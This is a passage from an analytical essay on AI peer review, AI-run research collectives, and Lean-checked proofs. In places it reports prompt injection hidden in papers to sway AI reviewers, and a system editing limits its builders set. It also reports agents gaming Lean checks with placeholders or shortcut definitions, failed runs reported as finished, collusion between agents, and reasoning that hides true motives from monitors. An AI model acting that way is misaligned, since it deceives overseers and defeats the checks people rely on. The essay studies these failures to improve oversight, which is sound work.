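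Different companies train their models on much of the same text in similar ways, which may be why switching to another company's model helps so little. Kim and colleagues (2025), whom Kohli cites, compared more than 350 language models. On some benchmarks, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. In Kohli's test, asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation slightly, to 0.46. Claude and GPT-4o had a correlation of 0.59, so King and Worthington gained less than they might have hoped by having an OpenAI model judge Anthropic's reviews, unless newer versions are less alike.

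Giving reviewers tools looks more promising. If a paper reports an average that doesn't follow from its data, a reviewer that runs the calculation will get the right number, whatever answer it would have given otherwise. The AAAI system could run code, but Biswas and colleagues did not measure how much of its advantage came from running code rather than from examining each paper in stages. Kohli did not test tools. New data should help for the same reason, since a repeated experiment can contradict every model at once. But models that share a mistaken assumption may misread the result in the same way. Researchers could settle much of this by letting the same nine models run code, then giving them new data, and recalculating *ρ* each time.

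Specialised training may also change which errors a model makes. *PaperCritic* describes a small model trained to assess whether papers are sound. The model scored 6 points higher than Claude Opus 5 on a measure that penalises both missed criticisms and unsupported ones. It would be a useful second reviewer if it also missed different things from Claude Opus 5, but the score doesn't measure that.

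### Preference for AI writing and hidden instructions

AI reviewers can also share preferences. In an experiment from *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, an automated system rewrote 60 randomly chosen papers, mostly changing their style and adding no new experiments. AI reviewers then gave the papers higher scores, according to *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026). The reviewers may have preferred writing like their own or rewarded clearer prose. To separate these explanations, researchers could have two models rewrite the same papers and check whether each model gives its own version higher scores.

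King and Worthington acknowledge that AI models tend to prefer AI writing. Musgrave points out that their study did not test whether the AI judge was responding to form or substance. The editors' verdicts suggest that self-preference isn't the whole explanation, but they covered only ten pairs. In an AI research collective, such a preference could lead AI reviewers to undervalue objections written by people, making it harder for outside critics to be heard.

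Authors can also deliberately exploit AI reviewers. A language model receives both its instructions and the paper as text, so sentences planted in the paper can influence its verdict. Some authors have hidden requests for favourable reviews in their submissions, and *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix* (2026) cites a benchmark that measures how well models resist such text. A trick that works on one copy of a model will usually work on the others, whereas an author would have to bribe three human reviewers separately.

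### Whether human reviewers are more independent

People also share errors, as the ulcer researchers did when they assumed that bacteria were irrelevant. Kohli estimates that ten human labellers were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones on his sentence tasks, about twice the figure for his nine models. But he treated people as interchangeable and sampled from their pooled answers, and his method counts whatever most people said as correct. If most people misread a sentence the same way, the method marks their answer as right and marks a model as wrong for reading the sentence correctly. It therefore can't detect the shared human errors that matter most here.

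Accuracy can also matter more than independence. Even three fully independent human reviewers would together catch only about 61% of the planted errors, far fewer than Claude Opus 5.5 caught alone in Rust's test. For familiar mistakes in clinical trials, one good AI reviewer is probably more useful than a panel of human reviewers.

Human reviewers may also be growing less independent. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) cites an analysis in which a detector classified about 21% of ICLR 2026 reviews as entirely AI-generated. Even people who write their own reviews may converge if they start from the same AI report. In a very small study described in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people who worked from a shared AI critique rated a paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original ICLR reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8.

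A person who reads the paper first still seems to add something that another AI model doesn't. Liang, Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4's comments on papers from *Nature* journals overlapped with a human reviewer's by 31%, about the same as the overlap between two human reviewers (29%). Suppose nine AI reviewers are worth two independent ones, and an equally accurate person's errors correlate at only 0.1 with each of theirs. If the editor gives the person's opinion about 31% of the total weight, the ten together are worth 2.65 independent reviewers. Adding any number of AI reviewers instead could not raise the total above 2.3. The 0.1 correlation is invented, and the benefit would disappear if the person were much less accurate than the models.

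An AI research collective would give its reviewers a harder task than any of these tests did. The experimenters planted errors that they or a language model could already describe. An agent that checks its own paper before submitting it will remove the mistakes it can recognise, so a reviewer running on the same model will mostly receive mistakes that the model can't recognise. Gusev and Bernal Neira had a fresh agent review every result in their experiment, which prevents an author's earlier reasoning from influencing the review, but the author and reviewer still share the same training. A model that catches 96% of planted errors might catch far fewer of the errors that remain after its own checks. Researchers could test this by collecting agents' papers that failed a replication and counting how often AI reviewers had objected to the faulty step beforehand.

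## AI-authored venues and populations of research agents

AI systems now write papers themselves. Nobody knows in advance what a reviewer should find in these papers, as an experimenter does after planting errors in one. In a few experiments, large groups of agents also review one another's work and compete for computing power. Most reports of these experiments come from the people who built the systems, and many of the independent tests used models that companies have since replaced.

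### Conferences and journals for AI authors

The Tokyo company Sakana AI built The AI Scientist, one of the first systems to go from an idea to a finished paper. Gusev and Bernal Neira note that the 2024 version needed a person to write a template for each experiment, and that the system sometimes edited the limits its builders had set on its programs. The 2025 version worked without templates. Sakana submitted three of its papers for blind review at an ICLR conference workshop. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and Sakana withdrew it, as agreed beforehand.

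One acceptance is weak evidence. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* points out that generating papers is cheap, so a developer can submit many and report only the successes. If reviewers accept a poor paper one time in five, a developer who submits three such papers has a 49% chance of at least one acceptance, and one who submits ten has an 89% chance. Sakana did disclose all three of its submissions.

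Sakana also built an AI reviewer to judge the system's papers in bulk. It combines five AI reviews into one decision. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), which appeared in *Nature*, reports that the AI reviewer agreed with human decisions about as well as the two 2021 NeurIPS committees agreed with each other. This is a modest standard because the committees often disagreed.

Agents4Science, held online in October 2025, was the first conference to require AI systems as the main authors. It received more than 300 papers and accepted 48. AI models scored the submissions, and human reviewers then read the highest-rated ones. *ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) later had two newer AI reviewers rate four of the accepted papers. Their average ratings were 3.0 and 3.8 out of 10, and they would have rejected all four from a leading conference. Nam and colleagues were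 promoting a rival system, and the four papers were written with only the models available in 2025.

Other venues are meant to be permanent. The preprint platform aiXiv, proposed in August 2025, accepts papers from AI systems and uses AI reviewers. Törnberg designed and runs MoltJournal, which applies his idea that authors should earn the right to submit papers by reviewing. Its editors judge a claim's importance separately from whether the evidence supports it, so a sound replication or negative result can enter the record. Editors keep their powers only if their past decisions hold up. Anyone can inspect the journal's rules and a log of its decisions, and later challenges can change a published claim's standing.

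These rules cover five of Törnberg's seven principles: reciprocal reviewing, accountable editors, separate judgements of soundness and importance, independent reviewers, and continuing correction. The other two are that people should set the collective's goals and that its rules should change when agents respond to them badly. Törnberg warns that promoting editors on past performance could encourage conformity. He describes the journal's design but gives no results from it.

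AI-written work has also reached ordinary conferences. A detector classified about 21% of ICLR 2026 reviews as entirely AI-written, but only about 1% of the submitted papers. Partial use of AI is much more common. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite early measurements in which researchers who seemed to use generative AI posted 36% to 60% more preprints.

### Two papers that experts rejected

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026) used a stricter test. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions, and people who had written those submissions graded the results. One question was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a table of data differs from the data a model normally handles. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for running the model, and separate computing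 power for experiments.

The agents did all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing crashed machines. Most of the collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors. The graders liked the literature reviews and thought the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own. But they rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agent working on tables abandoned six approaches in its first fourteen hours. It then spent the rest of the project arguing that no such detector could exist, which one grader called "a huge leap".

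AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the human graders later raised, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. But the agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, when they needed to redesign their experiments or start again. They mostly failed to meet Longino's condition that a community take up criticism.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them. Some of the study's leaders were also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself uncontrollably, which they disclosed. When the researchers repeated the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol, it failed in similar ways. It did find a dataset with real changes, while Opus 4.8 had relied mainly on artificial ones.

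Newer models may not fail in these ways. On Terminal-Bench Science, a set of 70 tasks from real research, Gusev and Bernal Neira report scores of 10% for Opus 4.8, 22% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 65% for OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra. The 65% figure comes from OpenAI. The benchmark also includes tasks such as data analysis and simulation, so a model could score higher without getting better at judging when to abandon an idea.

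### Better results with the same model

In September 2026, Nam and colleagues at Google reported much better papers from ScientistTwo, a system that also used Opus 4.8, along with Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash. ScientistTwo starts from a published conference paper and its code. It proposes improvements, tests them on part of a benchmark, and drops those that do badly. It then removes components one at a time to see which matter, writes a paper, and runs further experiments in response to an AI reviewer.

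ScientistTwo improved on the published method in 86 of 107 cases, with a median gain of 7.7%. Each attempt took two to three days and cost about $3,800. Nine human reviewers compared 33 of the resulting papers with accepted human-written papers and rated the two groups equal overall. They slightly preferred the methods in the human papers and the experiments in ScientistTwo's. The system's builders ran this evaluation, and it excluded problems for which the system had failed to produce a paper.

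The system revises its papers to satisfy an AI reviewer called ScholarPeer, so a high score from ScholarPeer is weak evidence of a paper's quality. Nam and colleagues therefore also evaluated the papers with the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which was not used in the revisions. The table gives the share of 49 papers that each reviewer would have accepted.

| Rounds of revision | ScholarPeer | Stanford Agentic Reviewer |
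|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 49% |
| One | 80% | 73% |
| Two | 94% | 69% |

The first round seems to have improved the papers, because both acceptance rates rose. In the second round, only ScholarPeer's rate rose. The outside reviewer's drop amounts to two papers, which could easily be chance, but the gap between the two rates is what Campbell's rule would predict.

The Stanford reviewer is not very strict either. In the test with Opus 4.8, it was the most lenient of the AI reviewers and recommended accepting early drafts of papers that the experts later rejected. Still, it rejected every paper from seven earlier systems that Nam and colleagues gave it, so it can tell ScientistTwo's papers from theirs.

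Earlier in 2026, automated and human verdicts differed noticeably. *MLReplicate* (2026) tested several research systems, and an automated review accepted 10 of their 37 papers. Human experts were much more critical of those ten. *ScientistOne* (2026) reports that AI reviewers gave papers from several systems their highest marks for clarity and their lowest for soundness. One paper, for example, claimed a delay of less than a millisecond when its own table showed 7.9.

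ScientistTwo's builders also checked whether its papers described the work accurately. Before they added an agent to compare each paper with its code, 11 of 49 papers described a method that didn't match the code. After that agent's corrections, all 49 passed the builders' audit.

The tasks may explain much of the difference between ScientistTwo and the agents whose papers the experts rejected. ScientistTwo had an existing method to improve and scores to measure its success, while the other agents had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer. Another possible cause, which Gusev and Bernal Neira emphasise, is the system built around each model, since a test measures the two together. Giving ScientistTwo the two unpublished questions would help separate these explanations.

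### Swarms that outran their reviewers

Gusev and Bernal Neira gave their agents a topic or a whole field, along with papers and software, and told them to make useful progress and not to stop. The agents had no score to improve. Most of them ran on GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, both released after the test that used Opus 4.8. The subscriptions cost $800 a month, while the same usage would have cost more than $15,000 at the companies' metered prices.

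In a few weeks the agents produced enough material for about 45 theoretical papers, 22 of them already drafted, and proposed eight programmes of laboratory experiments. At three days per item, one person would need more than seven months to check these 53 items. Gusev and Bernal Neira found no major scientific error in what they had checked, but they don't know how much of the rest is correct or new. They describe most of it as ordinary research of the kind that fills journals.

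The agents did correct at least one serious mistake. They had built a program to check mathematical bounds and reported that it certified bounds for 269 of 289 benchmark problems. Another agent later audited the checker and found that it was accepting steps it should have rejected. The agents withdrew the claim, repaired the checker, and found that only 188 of the bounds still passed. A new run certified 203. Before any person looked at the work, agents had caught every error that Gusev and Bernal Neira knew of. That record can't include errors that both the agents and their reviewers missed, and no outside expert has yet graded the drafts.

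### Research City

The agents in a swarm choose their own work. Asaria and colleagues, at the Canadian company Transformer Lab, wanted a population of agents that allocates resources more like human science does, so they built one called Research City. By their count it has about ten thousand researchers, but only a few hundred "principal investigators" propose projects. Each principal investigator who wins a grant directs about a hundred agents.

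A person called the mayor announces a topic and a budget. Every principal investigator in the invited laboratories can propose a project or argue in writing against doing one. Three AI judges then score the proposals separately, one for method, one for value and one for boldness, and the best proposals receive computing time. Some investigators are sceptics, who compete for money to replicate or refute other laboratories' results. By the time of the report, the laboratories had submitted about 150 proposals and won a few dozen grants.

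The mayor first asked for better ways to train language models. The laboratories converged on "growth", which means training a small model and then enlarging it instead of training a large one from scratch. One laboratory found a small gain but couldn't say whether to count the computing used to train the small model. If, for example, training from scratch took 100 units of computing, and growth took 20 for the small model and 50 for the enlarged one, growth would save 30% with the small model counted and 50% without it.

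Another laboratory rebuilt the experiment, included the small model's training in the total, and reported that growth reached the same quality with about 30% less computing. It trained from scratch three times, and the differences between those runs were almost a hundred times smaller than the gain, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But all the runs used the same data and code, so repeating them couldn't reveal a mistake in either. Other laboratories that had never exchanged messages with it tested the claim and didn't all agree. The mayor has since announced a grant to settle the question. No outside researchers have reviewed the papers.

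The disagreement is mildly encouraging because the population funded several tests and recorded that the results conflicted, instead of agreeing too early as Zollman's simulated researchers sometimes did. But the laboratories were less separate than they looked. In one project, an agent found another laboratory's experiment in a list of running jobs, mistook it for its own earlier work, and cited its figures.

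### When submitting is cheap

One small call in Research City drew almost a hundred proposals, since an agent can write one with hardly any effort. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated how such habits affect a whole publication system over ten years in *Science Utopia?*. Across 61 simulated worlds, more than 40,000 language-model agents chose topics, submitted papers, reviewed one another and applied for grants, and had to leave if their budgets ran out.

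The agents submitted real papers from a public archive rather than doing their own research, and the reviewers saw only the titles, abstracts and topics. The simulation can therefore show how rules affect workloads and careers, but not whether those rules make science more accurate.

Adding researchers barely changed the reviewing burden, because newcomers review papers as well as submit them. Letting authors resubmit rejected papers raised the burden from 2.25 to 6.64 reviews per active reviewer. Stricter acceptance standards also increased it, because more papers were resubmitted the next year. When Jin and colleagues doubled the number of papers an agent could submit from each project, published output rose by 63–69%. But with a fixed supply of grants, the share of the original researchers still active after ten years fell from 39% to 24%.

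In the simulation, worlds full of agents that jumped to distant topics covered a wider range of topics at first, but these agents had more papers rejected and ran out of money sooner. Over ten years, worlds full of agents that moved to neighbouring topics stayed more diverse.

Real science may already be narrowing. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (*Nature*, 2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues analysed 41.3 million papers. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, but the range of topics studied shrank by 4.63% with AI adoption. One likely reason is that AI works best where data are plentiful, so it draws people to the same questions. Productive scientists may adopt new tools sooner, so the threefold difference may not all be due to AI. Most of the papers also predate research agents. Research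 City's laboratories converged on growth even though Asaria and colleagues had created some investigators to avoid popular approaches. The mayor probably added to this by basing later calls on the laboratories' earlier papers.

### Comparing populations under different rules

Human institutions are hard to compare, because two universities with different rules also have different staff, budgets and histories. Törnberg proposes experiments on matched populations of agents instead. Each population would have the same models, tasks and computing power, and the experimenter would change only the rules. For example, some populations might have to review to publish, while others would review voluntarily.

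Törnberg would measure how well each population does research using problems with known solutions, papers with planted errors, and replications by outsiders. He would separately measure whether the agents keep to the goals people set and avoid unauthorised coordination, because a rule could improve the research but weaken human control. He also expects rules to interact. Compulsory reviewing might produce useful reviews if somebody grades them but empty ones otherwise. Testing this would take four kinds of population: one with both rules, one with neither, and one with each rule alone.

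Very large populations would not make such an experiment conclusive. Ten thousand agents in one city share a mayor and the same early chance events, so together they provide only one observation of how the city's rules work. An experimenter would need to run many cities under each set of rules, and smaller cities would be cheaper to run. Jin and colleagues did something similar when they compared ten matched sets of worlds with different mixes of researchers.

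Asaria and colleagues cite two other experiments that come close. In simulated markets, enforced rules reduced severe collusion between language-model agents from 50% of runs to 5.6%, while a written instruction not to collude made no reliable difference. This supports Merton's emphasis on institutional control, but the agents were setting prices rather than doing research. In the other experiment, 16 research agents organised with review panels and reputations produced findings that were better and more novel than those of agents working alone on the same budget. The organised agents differed from the others in several ways, so it is unclear which rule helped.

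No published study seems to have given matched populations of research agents different rules and then had outsiders replicate each population's findings. Asaria and colleagues plan to compare Research City with an unorganised swarm and with a central planner, giving each the same computing power, and to have human reviewers read the best papers. That would show which arrangement produces papers that reviewers like. Learning which produces true findings would also require repeating a random sample of each population's experiments, including some from papers the AI reviewers had rejected.

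## Machine-checked proofs and complete research records

AI agents working under rules borrowed from human science have so far produced some good papers and a great many unchecked ones. But agents can use safeguards that have rarely been practical for human scientists. In mathematics, they can write proofs that a small program checks step by step, so readers don't need to trust the author or the reviewers. In other fields, software can record everything the agents do and publish their failures along with their successes, and a hundred agents can analyse the same data in a day. These safeguards are the strongest reason to think AI research could correct its errors better than human research does.

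### How Lean checks a proof

In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no way of stacking spheres is denser than the way greengrocers stack oranges. Twelve referees spent four years on the proof and said they were 99% sure it was correct, according to Xataka's Spanish explainer *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática*. Hales then organised a project to check the proof by computer, which took until 2014.

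A proof assistant is software that checks every step of a proof written as code. The best-known today is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura began in 2013 while working at Microsoft. In Lean, a large program called the elaborator translates the author's shorthand into a minimal logical language, and a much smaller program called the kernel checks each step of the translation. If a bug in the elaborator produces a faulty proof, the kernel should reject it. The kernel examines only the steps, so it checks a proof the same way whether the author is a famous mathematician or an agent trying to cheat.

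Readers still have to trust the axioms and the checker, and trust that the formal statement matches the claim the author meant to prove.

Axioms are the assumptions that Lean accepts without proof. Three are standard, and a command lists every axiom a proof uses. People need that list because Lean also has a placeholder, called "sorry", that makes it accept a step nobody has proved. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) describes an audit that ran the command on every proof by three AI models that Lean had accepted. For one model working on university competition problems, 19 of 44 proofs relied on the placeholder. All 19 had passed the usual check, which searches the author's code for the word "sorry".

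Lean's kernel is short enough for people to audit, but Lean has had bugs. Programmers have therefore written versions of the kernel in several languages, as the Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains, and a bug in one version is unlikely to be in another. Panels of AI reviewers mostly lack this independence.

Extra kernels can't help if the formal statement is wrong. Suppose an agent tries to prove Goldbach's conjecture, the unproven claim that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, but mistakenly writes "every even prime greater than 2 is the sum of two primes". This takes two lines to prove, because no even number greater than 2 is prime and a claim about every member of an empty set is automatically true. Lean would accept the proof, and the list of axioms would look normal. A reviewer could catch the mistake by asking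 for one number that meets the statement's conditions.

Definitions can hide a similar problem. If the agent's code defines a prime as any whole number greater than 1, Goldbach's conjecture becomes easy to prove, because every even number *n* greater than 2 equals 2 + (*n* − 2). Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a study by Paglieri and colleagues (2026) in which a research swarm passed 34 of 71 Lean tasks by using a shortcut in a definition. The list of axioms doesn't reveal such shortcuts, because they change what the statement means without breaking the logic.

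Honest authors make these mistakes too. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026), an audit of Lean problem sets, found statements with contradictory conditions and others that omitted an assumption the theorem needed. In a formal proof about the physics of gases, Lean had accepted a theorem that a human reviewer noticed covered only the function that is zero everywhere. Still, comparing a statement with the intended claim is far less work than checking a proof, since the statement and its definitions are usually much shorter.

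### The results of 2026

The Riemann hypothesis is the 1859 conjecture that all the "nontrivial" zeros of the zeta function lie on one line. If it is true, the count of primes stays as close as possible to the usual estimate. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that a staff member with no mathematical training had asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt a proof. The model failed, but it proved that more than 66% of the zeros lie on the line, up from a previous best of about 42%. People condensed its argument, and a Lean version followed. A mathematician then reached the same figure by a different method, the kind of confirmation that Duede and Evans value most in experimental science.

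On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the whole hypothesis. He released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the communities behind Lean and Mathlib, its shared library of mathematics, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independent checkers had accepted the proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT found that it used only Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).

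Two tools also confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly the statement of the hypothesis that was already in Mathlib. Other people had written and vetted that statement, so neither he nor Claude could have adjusted it to suit their proof. Using that statement serves the same purpose as committing to an analysis before the data arrive.

The other major result concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning its speed becomes infinite in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, announced a proof that it can. About ten thousand agents found the proof in 88 hours, and the Lean version took another 17. In this proof, an outside force pushes the fluid. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for each of seven problems,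 including this one and the Riemann hypothesis, allows such a force, but the unforced version remained open.

In October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by the same unreleased model. Many came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. Mehta's *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* puts the number of manuscripts at 719. The table shows the status of the best-known results in late November 2026 and draws partly on Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*.

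| Result | Computer check | Human review |
|---|---|---|
| Over 66% of zeta zeros on the line (August) | Lean proof | People condensed the argument, and a second proof by another method agrees |
| Navier–Stokes with an outside force (September) | Lean proof, which outsiders' own checkers also accepted | Mathematicians thought it correct, but review of the 166-page paper was incomplete in late September |
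| Existence of Yang–Mills theory, a framework in physics (October) | No public proof to check | A committee of five physicists has the 1,147-page proof |
| Riemann hypothesis (November) | Lean proof, certified by specialists | Nobody has read all of it |
| Navier–Stokes without an outside force (November) | Impossible until the team releases a missing data file | Nobody outside the team has checked it |

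Clay has awarded no prize for any of these. It said on 11 September that the Navier–Stokes problem had "apparently been settled", but on 22 November it still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians.

### When the written proof and the Lean proof differ

Most mathematicians learn from written proofs, but a Lean certificate doesn't necessarily show that the written proof is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give a school-level example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They asked a chatbot to translate into Lean a proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. Their proof wrongly factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which equals −1 when *x* is 0. The chatbot used the correct factorisation, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and returned a valid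 Lean proof. The theorem was true, but anyone who took the certificate as a check on the written argument would have accepted a wrong argument.

They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof. One lemma in the paper bounds the first *m* derivatives of a function (its rates of change, the rates of change of those, and so on) using *m* + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest Lean theorem needs *m* + 5, so it proves a weaker result than the paper claims, and its argument is somewhat different. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

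Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no algorithm can translate every mathematical text faithfully, because resolving the ambiguities in ordinary language is harder than any problem a computer can solve in general. A translation of a particular paper can still be right, but somebody has to compare it with the original, and the comparison takes longer when readers want to rely on every lemma and not only on the final theorem.

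### Whether mathematicians need to understand a proof

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), the computer scientists De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem through a social process. Colleagues read the proof, explain it to students, simplify it and use it in their own work, which tends to expose mistakes. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis were attacking proposals to prove computer programs correct by formal methods. They thought such proofs would be too long and dull for anyone to read, and so would never earn the same trust.

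The Riemann proof counts against them on trust, since within a day specialists were fully confident in a proof nobody had read. But a social process had examined the tools and the statement, though not the proof. Over many years, people had written Mathlib's definitions, argued about them, and built rival checkers.

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis were closer to right about understanding. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge said he was presenting the argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics". In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said that the Navier–Stokes paper "is not written for humans" and would need serious rewriting before it could teach them much.

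Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration on 11 September called *A severe misalignment of AI in mathematics*. They argued that AI companies' push to use mathematical problems as benchmarks is "detrimental to the science of mathematics", and asked mathematicians, the companies and society to address it urgently. OpenAI responded by setting up an independent advisory group of mathematicians, which will help it review and share results but will not advise it on how fast to pursue them. Gusev and Bernal Neira share the concern about rushed announcements but don't think the harm comes from choosing famous problems. Anyone with access to the models can attempt such problems, so they would prefer research institutions to adapt.

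I think the mathematicians are complaining that a certificate lacks something it was never meant to provide. For step 5, which is only about trusting what a collective concludes, a Lean proof with a carefully vetted statement is better evidence than a panel of reviewers. But it covers only claims that people can state formally, which leaves out most of medicine and every other field where answers have to come from slow experiments.

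### Where the ideas came from

A certificate also doesn't record a result's provenance, meaning which agent, model, data and steps produced it. The Navier–Stokes proof led to a dispute over this. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had worked with Alpöge for almost a year on closely related problems. They kept their drafts in OpenAI's Codex and made a breakthrough in mid-August. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes both sides. Buckmaster says OpenAI eventually agreed that it had sent its first prompt after word of their work reached the company. He also says he got no answer when he asked again whether the model had been trained on their sessions. OpenAI says it started work after hearing rumours on 1 September that two of Clay's problems had been solved.

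*OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI first said it could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. OpenAI later said an internal investigation had confirmed that Buckmaster's prompts could not have influenced the system. Nobody outside OpenAI has been able to check this.

A complete log of the agents' 88 hours would not settle the dispute either. It would show what the agents read during the run, but a model may also have learned an idea in training. Even a true rumour that a problem is solvable helps, because a company can then direct its computing power at that problem. Outsiders would also need a record of the training data to establish where an idea came from.

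### Logs, reruns and failures

Outside mathematics, the closest thing to a machine-checked proof is a good research record. The cancer replication project and SCORE found that human scientists often keep poor records. An AI agent's computer can automatically save every command, dataset, program version and random seed. Anyone with these files can rerun the analysis and should get the same numbers.

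The computer can also publish every run, including failed ones, as soon as it ends. This would leave much less room for selective sharing, as long as the agent can't start unrecorded runs and an outsider can confirm that the log is complete.

The software has to record failures directly, because agents' reports are unreliable. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe a test of ten models on complete scientific workflows. Three-quarters of the failed runs still ended with a message that the work was finished. In another study they cite, automated checkers caught nearly all planted execution failures when they had the logs, but were worse at noticing when a paper's description didn't match its code.

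### Many analyses of one dataset

Records also make it practical to ask whether another sensible analyst would have reached the same conclusion. In a study of financial markets, 164 human teams tested the same six hypotheses on the same data and disagreed widely. This took 343 researchers the equivalent of 27 years of work. In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), Gao and Xiao gave 150 Claude agents ten years of trading data for one fund and a similar set of hypotheses, which cost $1,558 and took about 25 hours.

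The agents disagreed too, mostly because they made different but defensible choices. Those that measured trading volume in dollars found that it rose by about 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found that it fell by about 4.6%. Both can be right. If 100 shares change hands at $10 one year and 95 at $12 the next, the number of shares falls by 5% and the value rises by 14%. A reader who saw only one report would not know that the answer depended on this choice.

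Gao and Xiao then had AI reviewers criticise the reports. Many agents changed their methods, but the spread of answers barely narrowed. Showing the agents the five top-rated reports narrowed the spread a lot among agents using the same measure, mainly because they imitated what they read. On volume, 87% of the agents that had measured dollars switched to shares, and 68% of those that had counted shares switched to dollars. Agreement reached by imitation is very weak evidence, and a collective that circulated its most admired papers could easily produce it.

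The agents also chose from a narrower range of methods than people did. All 150 fitted a trend line to the data. None calculated relative changes, as 58% of the human teams had, so a hundred agents can miss a reasonable method that a handful of people would have used. The wording of the instructions may partly explain the narrower range. The agents' choices also depended on the model they ran on. To measure market efficiency, every agent running on Opus chose one statistic, and 87% of those running on Sonnet chose another.

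Gao and Xiao's second system lists the possible choices directly. One agent proposes alternatives to a published analysis, a second rejects the indefensible ones before anyone has seen a result, a third runs the rest, and a fourth reviews the code. They applied it to ten papers from a management journal, at a median cost of $56 each. The system reproduced the original estimates of all ten. But the share of valid analyses that found a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the published one ranged from none to 78%, depending on the paper and the outcome. In one paper, the share was 58% among analyses that used the paper's definition of the outcome and 2% among those that used another definition.

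These figures show how little a successful reproduction establishes, but they don't show that the conclusions are false. The direction of the effect usually held, the ten papers were not a random sample, and agents decided which analyses counted as valid. An error in the measurements would remain in every rerun and alternative analysis, and only new data could reveal it.

### Reading an agent's reasons

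Many logs also contain the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. Nobody can read a scientist's thoughts, so these logs could reveal more than human records do, but the written reasoning may leave out whatever actually determined the action. An agent might drop two days of data because they spoil its result, but write that a sensor seemed faulty. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a study that found untested claims in about half of the reasoning it examined. In September 2026 OpenAI reported reduced monitorability in its model GPT-6 Astra, meaning that people have a harder time telling from the model's reasoning what it is doing. Gao and Xiao's system accordingly requires files that another agent or a program can check, rather than accepting an agent's statement that a task is complete.

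A better test of an agent's reasons is to rerun it with one thing changed. If the data from the two days now supports its hypothesis and the agent still drops them, the faulty sensor becomes a more believable explanation. If it keeps them, it probably dropped them the first time because of the result. Gunsilius and colleagues' replays use the same idea to correct *p*-values. A human scientist would remember her first decision, but a developer who has kept the old model can restart an agent from the same point. The test works only if the agent doesn't recognise it.

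## Whether a truth-seeking research collective would be safe

Proof checkers, logs and reruns help people decide whether to believe what AI agents report. Step 6 of the argument is that a collective with good scientific institutions might also be safe for people. Its safety depends on whether it reaches accurate conclusions, reports them honestly to outsiders, and pursues acceptable ends. A weapons laboratory could meet the first two conditions by measuring accurately how lethal a gas is and reporting the figure truthfully to the army, but the gas would still kill people.

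Merton's norms mostly concern accuracy. Universalism and organised scepticism are standards for judging claims, and disinterestedness rules out bending those standards. Sharing results also encourages honesty, but mainly among specialists. None of the norms helps a scientist choose what to investigate or what to do with the answer. Merton saw part of this problem in *Science and the Social Order* (1938), where he described scientists' faith that their work must benefit society in the long run as a "confusion of truth and social utility".

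### Competent research with harmful ends

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, kept some of the openness of ordinary science among its own scientists. Its military head, General Leslie Groves, wanted them to know only what their jobs required. But Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory, held regular meetings where scientists could discuss the whole problem, and this helped them build a working bomb.

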